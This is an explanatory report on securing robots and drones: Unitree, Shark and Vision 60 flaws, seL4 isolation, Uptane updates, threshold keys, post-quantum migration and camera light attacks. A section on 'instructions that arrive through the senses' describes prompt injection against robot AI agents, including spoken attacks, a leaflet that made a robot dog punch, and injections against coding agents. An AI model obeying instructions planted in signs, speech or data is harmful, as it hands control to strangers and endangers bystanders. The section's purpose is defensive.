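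In the second Unitree case, which Laflamme published in August 2026 as UniBLEed, each G1 EDU robot had its own key. The robot gave this key in encrypted form to any nearby device, and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the cloud did so for any logged-in Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. Laflamme could therefore get the key without breaking the encryption and use it to access the robot's Wi-Fi setup functions. Further flaws in those functions gave full control of the computer that moves the robot. Laflamme also showed that one G1 could attack another, but tested this on only two robots in one room.

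The Shark vacuums' certificates were also genuine, but a cloud rule gave them overly broad permissions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes a security tester who calls this a classic "authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

The vacuums' second weakness was that they passed almost any short command from the cloud straight to the operating system. If they had accepted only a fixed list of commands, such as "start cleaning" and "return to dock", an intruder could have annoyed their owners but not opened the camera feed.

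In the version of the Vision 60 robot that INCIBE described in 2025, the control link had neither encryption nor authentication, so an attacker could record genuine traffic and then send the robot any valid command. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) reports three more flaws in a later version of the control app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, watch its cameras, steer it and use its emergency stop. An intruder could also disconnect the real operator and prevent them from regaining control. These flaws are more serious because armed forces and security teams use the robot.

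How quickly a maker can close such gaps depends partly on where they are. A change in the cloud protects every machine at once, but new firmware has to reach each one through the update channel.

| Case | Where the fix belongs | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Firmware | Unitree said in September 2025 that most fixes were complete and would follow soon |
| UniBLEed | Cloud and firmware | Cloud fixed in July 2026; firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack |
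| Shark | Cloud | Fixed on 20 July 2026 |
| Vision 60 (2025 and 2026) | Robot software and control app | INCIBE lists no fix for either set of flaws |

There is little evidence on UniPwn. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) shows a picture from May 2026 of someone running commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password. This resembles UniPwn, but without the firmware version, it may just be a robot that nobody had updated.

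INCIBE's official record for UniBLEed, *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. Laflamme had not tested the newer version, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Updating still matters after the cloud fix because, as The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) points out, anyone who already has a robot's key does not need the cloud.

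A cloud fix can be slow too. SharkNinja, the maker of the vacuums, took 141 days from the researcher's first report to fix the flaw. Until a fix arrives, owners can switch off Bluetooth and connect the robot only to an isolated Wi-Fi network, as Mayoral-Vilches advised for Unitree robots in IEEE Spectrum.

### Confining an intruder to one part of the software

Even careful checks can fail, so designers separate a robot's programs to stop an intruder in one from controlling the rest. If eight programs can all send messages to one another, an intruder has 8 × 7 = 56 one-way channels to try. A delivery robot might need only ten. The designer lists those, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, blocks the other 46.

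This works only if the kernel has no exploitable mistakes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The engineers used seL4, a small kernel whose developers had produced a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code matches its specification and keeps programs apart.

The programme began with an attack on ordinary vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that a red team of professional testers had six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious flaws in every vehicle. The testers could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator and fly it themselves. One route was through the camera software, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From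 Attack* (2017). From there, a memory-protection flaw gave the testers access to the encryption keys, which they overwrote to replace the ground station with their own.

The engineers then rebuilt most of the quadcopter's software and proved that it discards every malformed or unauthenticated message. They put non-critical programs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Linux and critical ones, such as ground communications, in separate seL4 components, as Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* describes. After another six weeks with full access to the source code, the red team had not broken in.

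They applied the same methods to the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a crew. DARPA's *HACMS* gives the results:

| What the red team had | What it reached |
|---|---|
| The original helicopter | The main computer, then flight control |
| The hardened helicopter, for six weeks | Nothing |
| Control of the hardened helicopter's camera software | Nothing beyond the camera software |
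| The same, in flight with two test pilots aboard | Nothing beyond the camera software |

The in-flight attack also included a virus on a USB stick that someone had inserted during maintenance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect flight safety.

This is unusually strong evidence for isolation, because the testers knew the design and started with a foothold inside. But it comes from one red team, and DARPA is describing the success of its own programme. The tests also excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly, which an owner cannot assume once a thief has the robot. Cofer and colleagues add that there is no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity, since the drone must obey that user.

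Unlike Little Bird, which could fly safely without its camera, a delivery robot steers by its cameras. An intruder confined to the camera software can't send commands to the motors but can still supply false pictures to the program that does. The robot therefore needs cross-checks between its sensors as well as isolation.

Rewriting the software also takes a lot of work. The HACMS team replaced about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. Collins Aerospace (2025) avoided this by running existing software for a group of drones unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a simulated surveillance mission while seL4 controlled everything that went in and out of the virtual machine. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) likewise proposes adding protection to existing drones instead of replacing their software. This approach leaves any flaws in the old programs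 but restricts what an intruder can do with them.

### Instructions that arrive through the senses

Some robots now contain an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and uses other software to carry them out. Anyone who can supply text to the model may be able to influence it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model should treat only as data, such as a web page or a sign.

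At the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented a prompt injection attack on the AI agent in Unitree's robots. The attack let them run code with full control of the system, according to the congress schedule. If an agent with such access responds to speech, anyone within earshot may be able to attack it by speaking, and a network password won't stop them.

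Printed words can have a similar effect. A Chinese-language report, iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, describes a 2026 demonstration by VicOne in Taiwan. VicOne's researchers had trained a robot dog's model to take a fighting stance when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart shape when it saw a smiling woman. They then placed a leaflet with phrases about combat readiness and hostility in large bold type in front of the woman's picture, and the robot dog raised its leg to punch.

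VicOne trained the model itself, so the demonstration does not show how a commercial robot would behave. The company also sells protection against such attacks. The leaflet covered part of the picture, which may have caused the change instead of the words. To rule this out, the researchers would have to repeat the test with a leaflet of the same size and harmless text. Both gestures were already in the model's training, so the leaflet at most switched the robot from one to the other.

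It is safest for a robot not to accept any text it sees or speech it hears as proof that someone is authorized to give it orders. It still has to read a "pavement closed" sign and understand a customer who asks it to open the lid. But it should open the lid only if it receives a code or a signed message from the customer's phone, however convincing the customer sounds.

Current models do not follow this rule reliably. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the words in a scene as parts of the same input, and it learns to treat them differently only through training. Other speakers at the 2025 congress presented working injections against widely used agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT Operator, and a tool that had generated injections for all the leading models. These demonstrations are a year old and do not include success rates, so an owner can't use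 them to estimate how often a newer model would fail.

Even a low failure rate would be a problem on the street. If a model ignores a hostile poster 99 percent of the time and 20 robots each pass it ten times a day, the poster will succeed twice a day on average. A well-chosen poster may also succeed more often than that, because all the robots run the same model and an attacker can test many versions on a copy at home.

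The robot should therefore enforce the rule outside the model. The model may propose actions only from a fixed list, and a separate program checks each one against the permissions of whoever sent the authenticated order. The model should have no tool for running arbitrary code. A limit in the motor controller that prevents a robot dog from striking at anyone within reach would work regardless of the text on the leaflet.

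The robot can still respond to a sign it can't verify by being more careful, such as by slowing down or taking another route, but no sign should let it drive faster, open its lid or leave its permitted area. A prankster could then delay a delivery with a false "pavement closed" sign, but could not get the meal by holding up one that says "open the lid".

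## Accepting only authentic updates

Makers fix flaws such as UniPwn by sending new firmware through the update channel, so they can't remove the channel as they might a spare USB port. It is also the robot's most dangerous interface, because it is designed to replace the robot's programs.

The maker's digital signature on each file keeps out forgeries, but a single signature leaves other attacks open:

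- Rollback: the attacker sends last year's version, which still has a valid signature but contains a flaw that the maker has since fixed.
- Freezing: the attacker intercepts the robot's connection and keeps offering the version it already has. The signature is valid, and the robot concludes that there is nothing new.
- Mixing: the attacker lets some files through and blocks others. Suppose the new driving software gives speeds in centimetres per second, but the old motor firmware expects kilometres per hour. An order to creep forward at 15 centimetres per second then becomes an order to drive at 15 kilometres per hour.
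- Key theft: someone who steals the signing key can send any program to every robot.

To stop the first three attacks, the robot needs signed information about which version is newest, which files belong together and how long this information is valid. Protecting against key theft requires several keys stored in different places, so that no single stolen key is enough to take over the fleet.

### How Uptane divides the work

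Many in the car industry regard Uptane as the de facto standard for secure updates. It covers road vehicles, but the same design could work for delivery robots and drones. An attacker should have to break into at least two separate systems to take over the updates.

Uptane uses two servers, called repositories. The image repository holds the update files and signed descriptions of them. People control it and change it fairly rarely, so they can keep its most important keys offline. The director repository decides which robot should install which file. It has to answer thousands of robots automatically, so its keys are on an online server that an attacker might reach.

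Each repository has four roles, and each role has its own keys:

- Root signs a list of the public keys for all four roles and states how many signatures each role needs.
- Targets signs the name, size and hash of each file. In the director, it also signs which controller should install the file.
- Snapshot signs a list of the current version numbers of all targets lists, which shows the robot which ones belong together.
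- Timestamp signs a short notice containing the hash of the newest snapshot.

Everything these roles sign has a version number and an expiry date. If the timestamp notice is valid for a day, an attacker who replays an old one can hide new updates from the robot for at most a day before the robot detects that the notice has expired.

An update to a delivery robot on its charger would go through these steps:

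1. Each controller in the robot signs a report of the software it is running. The main computer bundles the reports, signs the bundle and sends it to the director.
2. The director compares the reports with its database, works out which files the robot needs and which are compatible, and signs a list for that robot.
3. The main computer gets the time from a secure source. It then checks the director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets information, in that order.
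4. If there is something to install, it checks the same four roles at the image repository.
5. It compares the two targets lists. The size and hashes of each file must agree.
6. It downloads each file, checks its hash and passes it to the right controller. The controller checks it again, installs it and reports the result.

The robot also monitors the download speed, because an attacker can slow the transfer almost to a stop without either end detecting a problem. It stops downloading when it reaches the signed file size, so nobody can fill its storage with endless data.

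Steps 3 to 5 make up full verification, which the main computer must always perform. A small motor controller may lack the memory for this, so Uptane lets it perform partial verification instead, checking the time and the director's signed targets list but not the image repository. A controller that can't do even this isn't allowed to receive updates over the air.

In *zk-ScalHard*, Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues (2026) measured Uptane's reference software for a vehicle with 100 controllers. The report to the director reached 98.6 kilobytes and took 15.4 seconds to check. They were promoting their own design, which needs only 809 bytes. A server can normally check a signature in well under a millisecond, so most of the 15 seconds probably comes from the reference software rather than the cryptography. A delivery robot with ten controllers would also send only about a tenth as much data.

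### What a thief gains from each key

| Stolen key | What the thief can do with it |
|---|---|
| Root | Appoint new keys for every role in that repository |
| Targets, image repository | Make a malicious file look genuine, although the director must still order it |
| Targets, director | Order the wrong genuine file, or target controllers that use partial verification |
| Snapshot | Almost nothing without the timestamp key, because the timestamp notice contains the genuine snapshot's hash |
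| Timestamp | Tell robots that there is nothing new |

A thief with the timestamp key can sign fresh notices, so the notices' expiry dates no longer limit how long a freeze lasts. If the thief also controls the robot's connection and blocks the owner's replacement keys, the freeze can last until the root information expires. Owners should therefore not set that expiry date many years ahead.

An attacker who steals both the snapshot and timestamp keys can combine file lists from different releases, but the robot still rejects any list older than the one it already has.

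A break-in at the director is the most likely serious key theft, because it exposes all the online keys at once. The attacker still can't get a malicious file past full verification, because the image repository's targets list doesn't include it. If the owner includes release counters and hardware identifiers in both repositories' targets lists, the attacker also can't make a machine install an older version or firmware for another model.

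A motor controller with partial verification is less safe because it relies on the main computer to make the comparison. An attacker who has the director's targets key and controls the main computer can install any firmware on the controller. Controllers that steer or brake should therefore use full verification if they can.

The two repositories also have to make their decisions separately. If the director automatically orders the installation of every new file in the image repository, a thief who can sign and upload files there can get them installed without compromising the director. A person should approve each release before the director offers it.

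### Requiring two keys out of three

Threshold signing requires a set number of separate keys to produce a valid signature. If two of three keys are required, a thief with one key can't forge an update, and the owner can still sign after losing one.

Suppose each key has a 2 percent chance of theft in a year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least two of the three is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12 percent.

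The same formula gives the chance of losing at least two keys, which is about 0.7 percent if each key has a 5 percent chance of loss.

| Keys required | A thief can sign | The owner can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 2% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.04% | 9.8% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.12% |

Two of two protects best against theft among the schemes that require two signatures, but it nearly doubles the risk of locking the owner out. For a small operator, two of three is a sensible compromise.

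These figures assume that each key is lost or stolen independently of the others, which isn't true if all three are kept in one building. If there is a 1 percent chance that a burglar takes everything in the safe, the risk of forgery rises from 0.12 to about 1.1 percent. A 1 percent chance of a fire that destroys all the keys raises the risk of lockout from 0.7 to 1.7 percent.

Keys kept in three cities can still share a weakness if one administrator knows every password or all the key devices have the same flaw. Signers can also approve a malicious file in good faith if they all get its hash from the same infected computer. Each signer should calculate the hash on a separate machine.

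A thief may copy a key without anyone noticing, so the owner should replace keys on a schedule. A key with a 2 percent annual risk of theft has a 26 percent chance of being stolen over fifteen years. If nobody replaces the keys, a two-of-three scheme has a 17 percent chance of failing in that time, because a thief can combine keys stolen many years apart. Replacing all three keys every year cuts this to 1.8 percent.

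### What researchers have proved about update protocols

A protocol with so many signatures and version numbers can contain a gap that reviewers miss. In *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*, Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in UniSUF, another update framework for vehicles. One team member works at Volvo and had helped design UniSUF.

The analysis used ProVerif, a program that represents messages as symbols and checks whether an attacker could break a stated rule. The attacker in this model can read, block, change and invent any message but can't break the encryption. The analysis confirmed that the attacker can't learn the secret keys or the software, make a vehicle install altered files, return it to a previously installed version or change the order of the steps.

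The proof assumes that the vehicle already has a genuine root certificate, that all parties know the correct time and that messages arrive within a limited delay. Someone with a jammer can break the last assumption. This mainly undermines the claim that every update eventually finishes. Hagen and colleagues argued for that claim from the design and did not prove it with the tool.

Formal analysis has also found mistakes in Uptane. Hagen and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis by Lorch and colleagues that rediscovered all five known weaknesses and found six new ones, which Uptane's standards body acknowledged. In a 2023 analysis, Kirk and colleagues generated attacks from a mathematical model and ran them against real hardware. Uptane's defences worked, but freeze attacks became possible when the software left out the expiry check.

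A supplier can use Uptane's file formats and still skip a check, so buyers should ask for a demonstration that a test robot rejects expired, old and mismatched files. A protocol proof also doesn't cover malware hidden in the program before the maker signed it. Uptane's scope excludes this threat, along with physical tampering outside the vehicle.

### Installing an update with nobody there

An authentic update can still fail halfway through. A phone's owner can take the phone to a shop, but a remote sensing station may need a helicopter visit. The usual solution is to give the machine two storage slots, A and B, each large enough for all its software:

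1. While the robot runs from slot A, it downloads the new version into slot B and completes all the checks there. If the power fails, slot A is unaffected.
2. Once the robot is parked and has enough charge, it sets a marker that means "start from B once" and restarts.
3. A watchdog, which is a separate hardware timer, begins to count down. Working software keeps resetting it. If the new version hangs, the timer runs out and restarts the robot from slot A.
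4. If the new version starts, it tests the cameras, motors, brakes and radio.
5. Only after these tests does the robot make slot B permanent. Slot A keeps the old version until the next update.

A robot with 8 gigabytes of software needs 16 gigabytes for two slots. Small controllers often lack space for a second slot. In that case, Uptane recommends storing a backup of the working version elsewhere, such as in the main computer. If an update fails, the robot should return all its controllers to the old version together, or it will be left with an incompatible mixture of versions.

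An update that breaks the radio is especially bad because the owner can't send a repair, so the robot needs to test the radio before it keeps the update. But if it returns to the old version whenever it can't reach the backend, someone with a jammer outside the depot can keep the whole fleet on software with a known flaw. It is better for the robot to test whether the radio hardware responds and to extend the trial if there is no signal.

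Automatic return also conflicts with rollback protection, which restricts the installation of old versions. Anti-rollback counters determine which old versions are acceptable. The maker gives each release a security number, and the chip stores the lowest acceptable number in fuses or other memory that can only count upwards. This prevents a thief from lowering the number, since a blown fuse can't be restored, while a counter in ordinary storage can be overwritten. At every start, the boot code rejects software with a number below the stored one.

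The robot should raise this counter only after the trial has succeeded. If it raises it earlier and the new version fails, the chip will reject the old version too, and the robot won't start.

The supply of fuses is also limited, so a chip with 32 of them for this purpose can raise its counter only 32 times, or about once every five and a half months over fifteen years. The maker should therefore increase the number only when a release fixes a security flaw. If a new version later proves harmful, the maker can still bring back the old program, but must first fix any known flaws and then sign it again with the higher number.

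Expiry dates work only if the robot's clock is roughly right. An ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses about ten minutes a year, which hardly matters here. Dangerous errors arise when the clock loses power or someone changes it. If the clock is a year behind, the robot can accept expired information as valid, and if it is a year ahead, the robot will reject every genuine update.

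A station that has been offline for months should ask a time server for a signed message that contains both the time and the station's own fresh random number. Satellite time alone is not enough, because an attacker can imitate the signals. The station can also store the latest time it has verified and reject any earlier time. If it has no connection, a technician can bring a signed time message on a device that has just been online, but the station still has to supply the random number first.

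### Authentic updates that did harm

After Jeep sent an update to its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids on 10 October 2025, some owners reported sudden power losses while driving, according to Cars.com's *24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue*. The cause was incomplete communication between the module that handles the car's radio connection and the processor that controls the hybrid drive, which could make the processor restart. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which Jeep's parent company filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 24,238 affected cars. NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints by 14 October. The company knew of no accidents or injuries.

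A trial start in a parked car might well have missed this fault, since owners encountered it on the road. An unattended machine should therefore keep the old version ready during its first days of normal work on the new one, and should treat a restart of an important controller in that time as a failed trial. The machine also has to reach a safe stop before it changes versions.

Jeep repaired the software faster than it could have recalled the cars to a workshop. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*, also from Cars.com, reports that an interim fix restored the previous version on the Saturday evening, one day after the faulty update. Owners had to click a message to install the faulty version, but the fix installed automatically. The car had to be switched on in an area with good mobile coverage, so a machine that has stopped in an underground car park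 would not receive such a fix.

Rivian's update of 13 November 2023 failed because an employee selected the wrong build, which had the wrong security certificate. The installation hung, and most functions on the vehicle's screens stopped working. The company's software head, Wassym Bensaid, called the mistake "a fat finger" in a post quoted in Electrek's *Rivian software update bricks infotainment system, fix not obvious*.

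Rivian had tested the correct build for over a month on at least 1,000 vehicles. Bensaid told Electrek that before releasing the wrong build, the company had tried it on at least two developer vehicles, which the bad certificate did not affect. Neither set of tests ran the released build on vehicles that the certificate would affect. The last test before a release should use the exact file to be released, identified by its hash, on machines with the same certificates as the rest of the fleet.

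NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2024) says that Rivian noticed the problem and cancelled the update within two hours. By then, 1,463 vehicles, about 3 percent of the company's consumer fleet, had installed it. The fault could also disable the windscreen defroster controls, so it was a safety defect. Rivian delivered a repair remotely through vehicle systems that still worked. It had fixed every vehicle by 19 November and knew of no injuries.

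Customers choose when to install Rivian's updates, which probably slowed the spread. Delivery robots that all update automatically at 3 a.m. have no such delay, so their owner has to create one by releasing updates in stages. A fleet of 2,000 could update 20 robots on the first night, 200 on the second and the rest on the third. If a fault affects a share *f* of robots at random, the chance that at least one of *n* robots shows it is

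1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

A fault that affects 5 percent of robots has a 64 percent chance of appearing in the first 20. A fault that affects 1 percent has only an 18 percent chance of appearing in that group, but the chance rises to about 89 percent once the second night's 200 robots are included. The first group should include old and new hardware, because a fault may affect only one type.

When an update fixes a security flaw, staging it gives attackers time to compare the old and new files, find out what the maker repaired, and attack robots that are still waiting. Encrypting the files makes the comparison harder. For an urgent fix, the owner can shorten each stage to an hour or two, which would still have limited a mistake like Rivian's.

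### Models, maps and settings are updates too

Jeep's parent company told the regulator that its interim correction used "an update to the backend policy". This means that changing a setting on a server was enough to prevent cars from losing power. Changing such a setting could also do harm, so an owner should protect it as carefully as firmware.

The same applies to anything else that changes how a robot behaves. New model weights can make it ignore a kerb, and an altered map can show a staircase as a ramp. A changed setting can raise its speed limit or switch off a sensor check. If only the program files need a signature, an attacker will change one of these instead. Road vehicle makers already have to manage software updates under UN Regulation 156, and it makes sense to put models, maps and settings through the same process.

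Maps may change every day, and the people who hold the offline keys can't meet that often. Uptane lets the image repository delegate signing for certain file names and hardware types to another team. The map team's key can then approve a new map but not new motor firmware. For particularly sensitive files, the owner can require signatures from two teams, such as the one that trained a model and the one that tested it on the road.

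Models also have to match the rest of the software. A model trained with the rear camera's picture as its fourth input will misread the scene if an older program sends the left camera's picture there. The director should treat a model as dependent on particular versions of the driving software and camera firmware, and the robot should update them together.

Even a properly signed setting should have limits. If a robot's motor controller can't accept a speed above 15 kilometres per hour, neither a thief with the settings key nor an employee who mistypes a number can make the robot go at 50. Such limits work less well for a model, since nobody can read its behaviour from its weights. Staff have to test each model in simulation and on a few robots before they sign it for the fleet.

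### Replacing keys in machines that last fifteen years

Uptane allows even the root keys to be replaced, provided each new root file has enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones. A sensing station that has missed three changes downloads the three files in order and checks each against the one before. Only the last file must be unexpired, so the station can catch up after years offline if the server has kept every version.

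Secure boot is less flexible because it starts from code in read-only memory and a key hash in fuses. The factory can store hashes for several keys and retire a stolen one by blowing a fuse. But blowing a fuse can't add a new signature algorithm, so if the read-only code can check only RSA signatures, it can't use a key for any other scheme. Medam and Bruce see a tension here in vehicle design because the fixed code is a strong foundation for security but has to remain secure as cryptography changes.

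Quantum computers have long been the reason to expect such changes. A large enough one could break RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that many devices use, such as ECDSA. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore standardised post-quantum signatures, which rely on different mathematics. ML-DSA uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. LMS and SLH-DSA rely only on hash functions.

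The new signatures are larger. Checking both Uptane repositories in full involves eight signed files, or 16 signatures if each file needs two keys. The last column shows how long a remote station would take to receive the signatures over a slow satellite link of 2,400 bits per second.

| Scheme | Public key | One signature | 16 signatures by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (P-256) | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 3 seconds |
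| RSA-3072 | About 390 bytes | 384 bytes | 20 seconds |
| LMS (1,024 signatures) | 56 bytes | 1,452 bytes | 1.3 minutes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 2.9 minutes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 7 minutes |

These differences are negligible for a delivery robot that downloads gigabytes over Wi-Fi. They matter more for small controllers with little memory and on slow internal networks. At 20,000 bits per second, sending one ML-DSA-65 signature takes at least 1.3 seconds, and sending one SLH-DSA-128s signature takes more than 3.

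LMS suits the first boot stage because its signatures are moderately small and its security depends on little besides the hash function. However, each key can make only a fixed number of signatures. The version in the table allows 1,024, which is enough for weekly releases over fifteen years (780 signatures). The signer must never use the same one-time part of the key twice, because reuse can let an attacker forge signatures. Restoring the signing device from an old backup can cause this mistake. SLH-DSA avoids the problem but has much larger signatures.

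### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Quantum computers are no longer the only reason to hurry. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that tests of unreleased AI models had led each company independently to flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because these flaws are mathematical, fixing code will not remove them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

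The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so an owner can't tell from the statement whether a particular robot's signatures are affected. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people in a post to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It is sensible to plan on that assumption, but his advice doesn't establish that both are broken.

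Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems, instead of several years from now. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of national security systems to speed up the change immediately. Eight technology companies supported a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

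Robots take longer to change than servers. One built in December 2026 to last fifteen years will still be in use in 2041. Stored video and maps are already at risk, because an attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. A forged signature, however, does harm only if a robot still accepts the old algorithm when the attacker learns to forge signatures with it.

The owner has to add support for ML-DSA signatures before attackers can forge old ones. The update that adds it has to carry an old signature, since that is the only kind the robot can check. Once attackers can forge old signatures, the robot can't distinguish the owner's new key from theirs. The owner should therefore install the new code and public key now, even if the backend isn't ready to use them. During the changeover, robots can require both an old and a new signature, so that a flaw in one scheme is not enough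 to forge an update. After that, the owner should stop robots from accepting an old signature alone, or attackers will use that option.

If a robot's read-only code can check only an old signature algorithm, its running software can still require a post-quantum signature before it writes anything to storage. This blocks forged updates sent over the network, but someone who opens the robot, or who has already taken over its software, could still install a forged program that the boot code accepts. If that risk is too high, the owner has to replace the computer, which would cost a million euros for 2,000 robots at 500 euros each.

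A buyer of new machines can avoid the expense by asking for both read-only code that already supports a post-quantum scheme and a fuse that disables the old scheme. Choosing a scheme just because it is new would be a mistake, though. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack from July that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. HAWK and ML-DSA both use lattices but rely on different mathematical problems, so the attack is not evidence that ML-DSA is weak.

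Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the ability to change algorithms is a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them. A hash-based signature is the more cautious choice for the part of a robot that can never change, with ML-DSA in the layers above, where the owner can still replace it. Machines that are rarely online should switch first, because a sensing station that connects once a year may have only one chance to receive the new key before the old signatures become unsafe.

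## Guarding cameras and lidar against light

Signature checks can't stop someone from shining a torch into a delivery robot's camera. Defences against this kind of interference depend on how the sensor turns light into numbers.

### How a pixel fills up

A camera sensor is a grid of pixels. During an exposure, light frees electrons in the silicon and each pixel stores them. The camera measures the charge in each pixel to get the brightness of one point in the picture. A pixel can hold only a limited number of electrons, and once it is full, or saturated, more light doesn't change the measurement. *Learning to See Through Flare* (Peng, Gemar and colleagues, 2025) models a camera whose pixels each hold up to 25,500 electrons.

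Suppose each pixel in a robot's camera can hold at most 10,000 electrons. At dusk, the pavement produces 2,000 electrons per pixel in each exposure, and an object lying on it is 10 percent brighter. If someone shines a light into the lens and adds 20,000 electrons to every pixel, all the pixels saturate and the camera can't distinguish the object from the pavement.

| | Pavement | Object | Difference | Noise |
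|---|---|---|---|---|
| No glare | 2,000 | 2,200 | 200 | 45 |
| Glare, same exposure | 10,000 (full) | 10,000 (full) | 0 | – |
| Glare, a tenth of the exposure | 2,200 | 2,220 | 20 | 47 |

The noise comes from the light itself, which arrives irregularly. If a pixel collects *n* electrons on average, its count varies by about √*n* from one exposure to the next. Without glare, the difference between object and pavement is more than four times the noise. With glare, cutting the exposure tenfold keeps the pixels from filling up, but the difference is then less than half the noise.

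No software can recover the object from the second row, because every scene bright enough to saturate the pixels produces the same recorded values. A program can fill in plausible pavement, but the result is a guess based on the surrounding pixels and the program's training images.

In the third row the object is still in the data, and averaging can recover it. Restoring the original clarity takes about 110 exposures. At 30 pictures per second that is nearly four seconds, in which a robot moving at 15 kilometres per hour covers 15 metres. Averaging blocks of about 110 neighbouring pixels is immediate, but anything smaller than a block disappears. A camera under glare may therefore still show a parked van but not a bollard.

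### From dazzle to deception

Laser dazzle is the temporary blinding of a camera by a laser beam, and it lasts only as long as the beam does. Dirt, grease and scratches on the lens scatter the light into halos and streaks, so a beam that would otherwise fill a few pixels can spoil much of the picture. Keeping the lens clean is a cheap way to limit this scattering.

Peng and colleagues put the threshold for permanent damage to silicon sensors at a million to a billion times the light level that saturates them. Shortening the exposure does not prevent damage, because an electronic shutter only discards charge while the light keeps heating the sensor. Staff can check for damaged pixels at the depot by taking a picture with the lens covered.

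Many cameras expose and read their pixels row by row, so an attacker can time a flash of light to affect only some of the rows. If a camera takes 20 milliseconds to go through 1,000 rows and exposes each for 1 millisecond, a 2-millisecond flash reaches about 150 rows and leaves a bright band across the picture. Researchers have used such bands to hide objects and imitate traffic lights. A global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, prevents the band but needs more complicated pixels. Another kind of timed attack targets cameras that combine several exposures into one picture.

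Infrared attacks use light that people cannot see but many sensors detect, typically as red, purple or magenta in the picture. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted a spinning infrared display in front of traffic signs and report high rates of misclassification across 12 image-recognition models at distances of up to 20 metres. The method works only if the camera has no infrared filter, and it needs a long exposure, which limits it to dawn or night with typical cameras. A passer-by would see an ordinary sign, so the owner can't rely on the public to report the attack.

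Deceptive projections and printed images use ordinary light at ordinary brightness, so filters and shutters don't stop them. The camera records the scene correctly, but the AI model misreads it, as with the altered speed limit sign and VicOne's leaflet. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and identified 20 methods, but found that few researchers had tested them under real-world conditions.

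### Flashing light and combined exposures

A single exposure can rarely capture both a sunlit wall and the shadow beside it. High dynamic range (HDR) cameras therefore often take several exposures in quick succession and merge them. One type of sensor uses exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. The shortest records the bright areas and the longest records the shadows. Merging works only if the lighting stays the same throughout.

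In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke this condition with a pulsed light. Their attack, FLASH, puts more light into some exposures than others, so the camera merges pictures that contradict each other. The attacker doesn't need access to the camera or exact knowledge of its timing.

They tried it on eight camera platforms. Seven were ordinary cameras in a dim room, with the light 2 metres away. To separate the effect of timing from that of brightness, they also tested a steady light of matching strength and a light that flashed at random frequencies. The table gives the share of frames that were at least 80 percent darker under FLASH than under each of these lights.

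| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% |

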